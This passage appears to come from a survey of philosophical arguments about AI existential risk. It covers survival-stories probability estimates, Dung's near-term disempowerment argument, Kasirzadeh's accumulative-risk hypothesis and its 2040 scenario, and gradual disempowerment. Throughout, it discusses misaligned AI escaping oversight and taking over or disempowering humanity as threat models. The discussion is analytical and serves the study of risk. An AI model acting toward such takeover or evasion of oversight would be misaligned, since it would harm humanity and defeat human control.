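They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance would need to give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent chance to keep P(doom) down to 5 percent. They consider that quite a strong commitment, but it may not be, since a moderate optimist who gives alignment and oversight independent 50 percent chances already gives them 75 percent between them. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, P(doom) falls below 5 percent once each has a chance of about 53 percent, and at 70 percent it is below 1 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on judging that the stories each have no better than about a 50 percent chance, and the challenges to each story have to support that judgment.

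The multiplication shows how much a modest objection can matter. Cappelen and colleagues told Svarc that they need instrumental convergence to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points. A drop from 50 to 45 percent raises P(doom) by a tenth, while a drop from 90 to 85 percent raises it by half, because the chance of failure goes from 10 to 15 percent.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that even a person with no information should not give every layer a 50 percent chance of working. Much oversight of powerful AI will probably rely on AI, and Grossi assumes that such oversight fails if alignment has failed. If AI-based oversight makes up half of all oversight, the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed is 25 percent, and P(doom) rises from 6.25 to 9.375 percent. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33 percent increase, but it is 50 percent.)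 The exact figure means little, since it comes from splitting unknown chances evenly, a rule that Grossi admits is controversial. But the original formula already required the chance that oversight works once alignment has failed, and it is easy to forget how bad conditions might be by then.

A failed attempt at one survival story can also make the next less likely to succeed. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban and research funding ends, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have to control it with outdated methods. The formula can allow for this only if whoever chooses the number for oversight distinguishes between a ban that nobody tried and one that failed.

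### A lower bound and an upper bound

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, also invites readers to assign probabilities to his premises. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true together. Suppose a reader gives P1 a probability of 80 percent, and gives the later premises 90, 70, 50 and 98 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.98, or about 25 percent. It could be higher, since AI could also disempower humanity in some way the premises leave out, such as a deliberate attack by the people who built it.

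This calculation can easily go wrong because P2 to P5 all have the form "if this, then that". Logicians often read such a sentence as a material conditional, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. On that reading, someone who thought misaligned AI was only 10 percent likely would have to call P4 at least 90 percent likely, even if they were sure that misaligned AI would never attack anyone.

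With the figures above, the separate probabilities of P2 to P5 as material conditionals are about 92, 78, 75 and 99.5 percent. Multiplying these by the 80 percent for P1 gives about 43 percent, but the right answer is 25 percent. The result is too high because the later premises also count as true in cases where an earlier step never happened. To avoid this, the reader has to estimate how likely each step is *given* the previous ones, as Carlsmith did.

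In a 2025 commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung points out that the survival-stories method errs in the opposite direction. If the list leaves out a way to survive, the product of the failure probabilities is too high, so it gives an upper bound. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to humans, who have not caused an existential catastrophe so far because nobody can do it alone and large groups that might want to would find it hard to coordinate.

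Cappelen and colleagues mentioned this possibility as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that this is an odd sort of oversight, since humans may not be overseeing anything, and that Cappelen and colleagues' arguments against oversight do not directly apply to it. He suggests using both methods together. If someone's lower bound was above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

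The three authors accept the scenario as a fifth survival story and agree that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, you will estimate the chance of attendance fairly well, because the friend is unlikely to stay away for a reason not on the list. But people know a lot about why guests miss parties. Nobody has yet watched a species live alongside machines more capable than itself, so there is much less reason to trust the list of survival stories.

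They are also unsure how much safety the fifth story would add. If the AI systems bargain, the aligned ones could secure a share of the world's resources for humans, which a cautious person would prefer to risking everything on one system. If the systems fight, or if the misaligned ones are more capable, humans could do much worse.

### Do the two bounds enclose the same thing?

The test works only if every disaster covered by the lower bound is also covered by the upper bound. The time frames meet this condition, because anything that permanently disempowers humanity by 2100 also does so within the next few thousand years.

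The two probabilities are hard to compare because they are for different outcomes. Suppose AI systems govern the world permanently and people live pleasant private lives under them. Dung counts this as permanent disempowerment because humanity can no longer determine its own future. Cappelen and colleagues count it as a loss of control that humanity survives. A reader could therefore consistently give Dung's conclusion at least 25 percent and the survival-stories disaster at most 6.25 percent, if they thought disempowerment would most likely take this mild form. How the estimates compare thus depends partly on Bales's question about what humans would actually lose.

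One fix is to reduce the lower bound. A reader who thinks Dung's scenario has an 80 percent chance of ending in extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy would cut the 25 percent to about 20. The other is to count loss of control as doom and re-estimate the probabilities of the survival stories, which would raise the upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues let readers substitute their own definition of doom. Under this one, some of the paper's versions of alignment, such as AI taking over world government and leaving people to flourish, would no longer count as survival.

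The upper bound also covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention, in their reply to another commentator, Kate Vredenburgh, that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of an AI race, without either having built such a system. AI would then have helped cause the catastrophe even though premise 1 was false.

### Survival stories nobody has thought of

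An entry for "other survival stories" could be added to an incomplete list, but Dung objects that nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. In Grossi's example, P(doom) halves to 3.125 percent if the moderate optimist gives the extra entry a 50 percent chance, but falls to about 0.39 percent if the entry turns out to contain four separate stories with a 50 percent chance each. The estimate changes with how the unknown stories are grouped, even though the facts about AI are the same. Past inventions also suggest that such forecasting is difficult. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

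An overlooked survival story can only lower P(doom), so if the moderate optimist's four estimates are right, it lies between zero and 6.25 percent, and an argument like Dung's may raise the lower bound. Grossi therefore goes too far in concluding that P(doom) probably cannot have even a range, only a value conditional on the unknown stories. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers use two measures similar to these lower and upper bounds, called belief and plausibility. In the standard theory, belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is the degree to which the evidence does not rule it out. The two can differ widely when little is known.

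## Atoosa Kasirzadeh's case for catastrophe by accumulation

Dung's argument and the survival stories both concern AI that is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks weaker AI could also cause an existential catastrophe, through harms that nobody would call existential on their own. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses:

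- Decisive: existential risk comes from superintelligence, which could suddenly set off an event so large that humanity dies out or suffers "an unrecoverable decline in its potential".
- Accumulative: existential risk from AI comes from smaller disruptions that build up over time and gradually weaken society's resilience, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Kasirzadeh's paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, uses the philosopher Toby Ord as its example of the usual view. Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This doesn't rule out a slow build-up. Kasirzadeh's own story ends with a trigger and a final collapse, which Ord could count as the decisive event. Carlsmith, whom she also cites for the usual view, doesn't fit it neatly either, because he adds up the damage from many incidents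 and allows the AI systems' power to grow over time. The hypotheses differ more clearly in what leads up to the catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis involves one superintelligent system, while the accumulative hypothesis involves many lesser systems that each damage some part of society. Kasirzadeh compares the second case to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

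### How a small failure becomes a large one

Kasirzadeh's method is systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It follows a failure through four stages:

1. **Disturbance.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in an AI model.
2. **Spread.** The trouble travels along the links between systems, as when one failed power station disrupts a whole grid.
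3. **Amplification.** Other AI systems may build on the first one's faulty output and make the error worse, or the effects may loop back and enlarge the original problem.
4. **Collapse past a threshold.** A glass under rising pressure holds until it suddenly shatters. A weakened society might likewise seem stable until one more shock.

She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, the gains from automation may go mostly to people who already have the means to adapt, which widens inequality. In politics, a government may increase AI surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with more surveillance. Military uses of AI affect relations between states, which affect what kinds of AI the states develop. Trouble in any of these areas can spread to the others.

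All of this is plausible but very general. The same four stages would describe a banking crisis, and Kasirzadeh does not measure how strongly the real systems affect each other.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. She calls it MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

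By this point in Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI-generated fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices, such as refrigerators, to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.

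Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

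The scenario shows how one problem can make another harder to solve, but it fits the hypothesis imperfectly. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is already fragile enough. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest, and it would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The scenario also ends before the catastrophe becomes existential, when recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

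Kasirzadeh compares the pathways on three points:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly, through nearly every part of society | Along particular routes, between clusters of linked institutions |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual build-up of disruptions that interact and wear down resilience |

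In the paperclip example, the AI gains computing power, which makes it better at gaining more. Kasirzadeh notes that nothing limits this process the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. On the accumulative pathway, society can correct itself at first but gradually loses that ability.

### The hypothesis as premises

Kasirzadeh does not set out her hypothesis as numbered premises. A restatement in the style of Dung's argument, which is not hers, might look like this:

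1. Disruptions caused by AI will accumulate faster than societies recover from them.
2. If they do, society's resilience will fall below a threshold.
3. Once it has fallen below the threshold, a trigger will come.
4. The collapse that follows will be impossible to reverse.

The first premise needs more than a steady supply of harm. Suppose AI does 2 points of new damage to society each year, and society repairs a fifth of all existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 10 points, where repairs equal new damage. Now suppose that existing damage also causes further damage, as when distrust makes people easier to manipulate. If it adds 15 percent of its own size each year, the total levels off at 40 points. If it adds 25 percent, the total grows without limit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how strong the feedback is compared with society's ability to recover. Kasirzadeh estimates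 neither, and she doesn't say where the threshold in the second premise lies.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, so a collapse in one region can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

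This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from the worst disruption of COVID-19. A global collapse would be harder to recover from than a local one, since no intact neighbors would be left to help, but that doesn't make recovery impossible. The decisive hypothesis explains permanence better, because a hostile superintelligence would still be around after the catastrophe and could stop the survivors from rebuilding. A blackout and a war need not leave behind any comparable obstacle.

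Another objection is that the model is too complex for anyone to predict how small disruptions will add up, which would make it useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex and the paperclip story leaves most of that out. She wants researchers to monitor how harms combine, look for early warning signs and test the hypothesis in computer simulations. That is a reasonable research program, but a more realistic model isn't automatically more useful. Until someone says which measurements would count against the hypothesis, almost any bad news about AI could seem to support it.

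Kasirzadeh makes it plausible that AI could contribute to a global breakdown. Her case that the breakdown could be permanent is weaker, and she does not show that either outcome is likely. She gives no probability and leaves quantification to future work. She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but both could still be improbable.

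### Disempowerment without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also describe a slow catastrophe, but theirs does not require society to break down. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who might refuse orders. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the security forces, these institutions will have less reason to serve people. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

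This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments automate to keep up with other governments. Fixing one problem may make another worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on it at the time when it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

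Collapse plays nearly opposite roles in the two accounts. For Kasirzadeh, it is the catastrophe. For Kulveit and colleagues, it used to limit how bad things could get, because systems that ran on human labor eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that runs on AI could keep working while people starve.

Their account also better explains why the loss would be permanent, since people could no longer use strikes, votes or revolts to reverse it. The loss fits Dung's definition of permanent disempowerment, but the account doesn't need his premise that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Cappelen and colleagues might count the milder version as a mere loss of control, which humanity survives.

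### Would people let it happen?

One objection to both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both accounts treat society as a passive recipient of technology. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, according to Jedlička.

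Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. The response to AI will depend on how people interpret it, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, whatever its finances. People may also organize resistance, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded limits on AI in 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

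Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. The upheaval could even prevent the technology from arriving, making the prediction self-defeating.

The charge about feedback is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway includes temporary recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback would stop containing the damage. But Jedlička is right that no such correction appears in the 2040 scenario, where people riot and resist surveillance but only make matters worse.

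Unrest and war are part of how Kasirzadeh's collapse happens, so conflict alone doesn't make it less likely. Conflict is a bigger problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires people to lose their influence without successfully resisting. They anticipate this objection and argue that AI surveillance and policing could make revolt ineffective. Historical evidence supports Jedlička only to a limited extent because, as he acknowledges, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His point about uneven adoption is more damaging to Kasirzadeh. If some regions depended on AI much less than others, they might survive the collapse and help the rest rebuild. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would always succeed, and he accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment.

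### Precaution when every step is small

Accumulation also makes it harder to know when to stop. In a commentary on the survival stories, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from the others, no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules, and the whole system became fragile. An AI accident might likewise come too late to serve as a warning, which weakens the hope that accidents will lead to a ban.

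A government might instead follow a precautionary principle, roughly that it should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, objects that what the principle permits depends on which choices the government considers together. Suppose each of 1,000 new uses of AI carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Each looks safe enough on its own and may bring large benefits, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. The principle gives no rule for whether to judge them singly or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given their record on climate change.

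Cappelen and colleagues agree about the politics, but think an ideal precautionary principle would require a ban at some point. They argue that this year's AI development makes next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology, so part of the later risk should count against today's decision. In their view, the total risk also keeps rising and must eventually pass whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

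The point about rising risk shows that there is a right time to stop, but that is little use to officials who can't recognize when that time has come. The point about dependence is more practical because it gives them a reason to act early. However, it will persuade only officials who already look several years ahead, and Vredenburgh's complaint was that officials don't look that far ahead.

Vredenburgh also argues that a technical plateau would not protect humanity from accumulative risk, since fairly limited AI could weaken society if people used it everywhere. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI that caused extinction over hundreds of years would not have plateaued in their sense. This keeps their model intact but makes a plateau less likely. Someone who gave it a 50 percent chance because they doubted that superintelligence was possible would have to lower that figure.

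### Joining social and existential risk

Researchers usually separate existential risk from AI's social or ethical risks, such as discrimination, disinformation and the loss of privacy. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of present-day AI, because hers were not "existentially serious". If social harms can add up to a catastrophe, it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of risk sharply. Kasirzadeh thinks the separation also leaves gaps in regulation, because people who assess immediate harms rarely ask how these might combine over the long term.

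Kasirzadeh recommends different measures for each pathway. Against decisive risk, she wants centralized control similar to that for nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. Against accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Vredenburgh similarly suggests that researchers could adapt the stress tests central banks use, which check whether banks could withstand a sudden shock, for other institutions that rely on AI. Kasirzadeh would also give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how superintelligence might fail.

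Others have used her idea to bring new subjects into AI safety. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that lost prosperity and unequal access to AI could cause polarization and eventually a catastrophe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative" more loosely, for harm that develops through repeated use. They imagine an assistant that keeps telling someone that other people can't be trusted. Each answer seems acceptable, but over many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other view, which could be a serious harm even if civilization doesn't collapse.

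Kasirzadeh's claim bears on a popular complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

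Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Attention is also not always zero-sum, since worry about future AI can strengthen the case for regulating today's AI. They do allow for some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk.

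They take existential risk to mean mainly extinction, through misuse, accidents or misaligned AI, so their analysis leaves out Kasirzadeh's pathway. If she is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and the two compete less than the complaint assumes. But her hypothesis also suggests a stronger complaint, that a focus on superintelligence could distract from social harms that are themselves becoming existential. Deciding how much money and effort to shift between the two would require estimating how much each of these harms adds to the danger. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications. Biased training data, for example, might add to the danger if it weakened trust in institutions, but it would be worth fixing even if it posed no threat to civilization.
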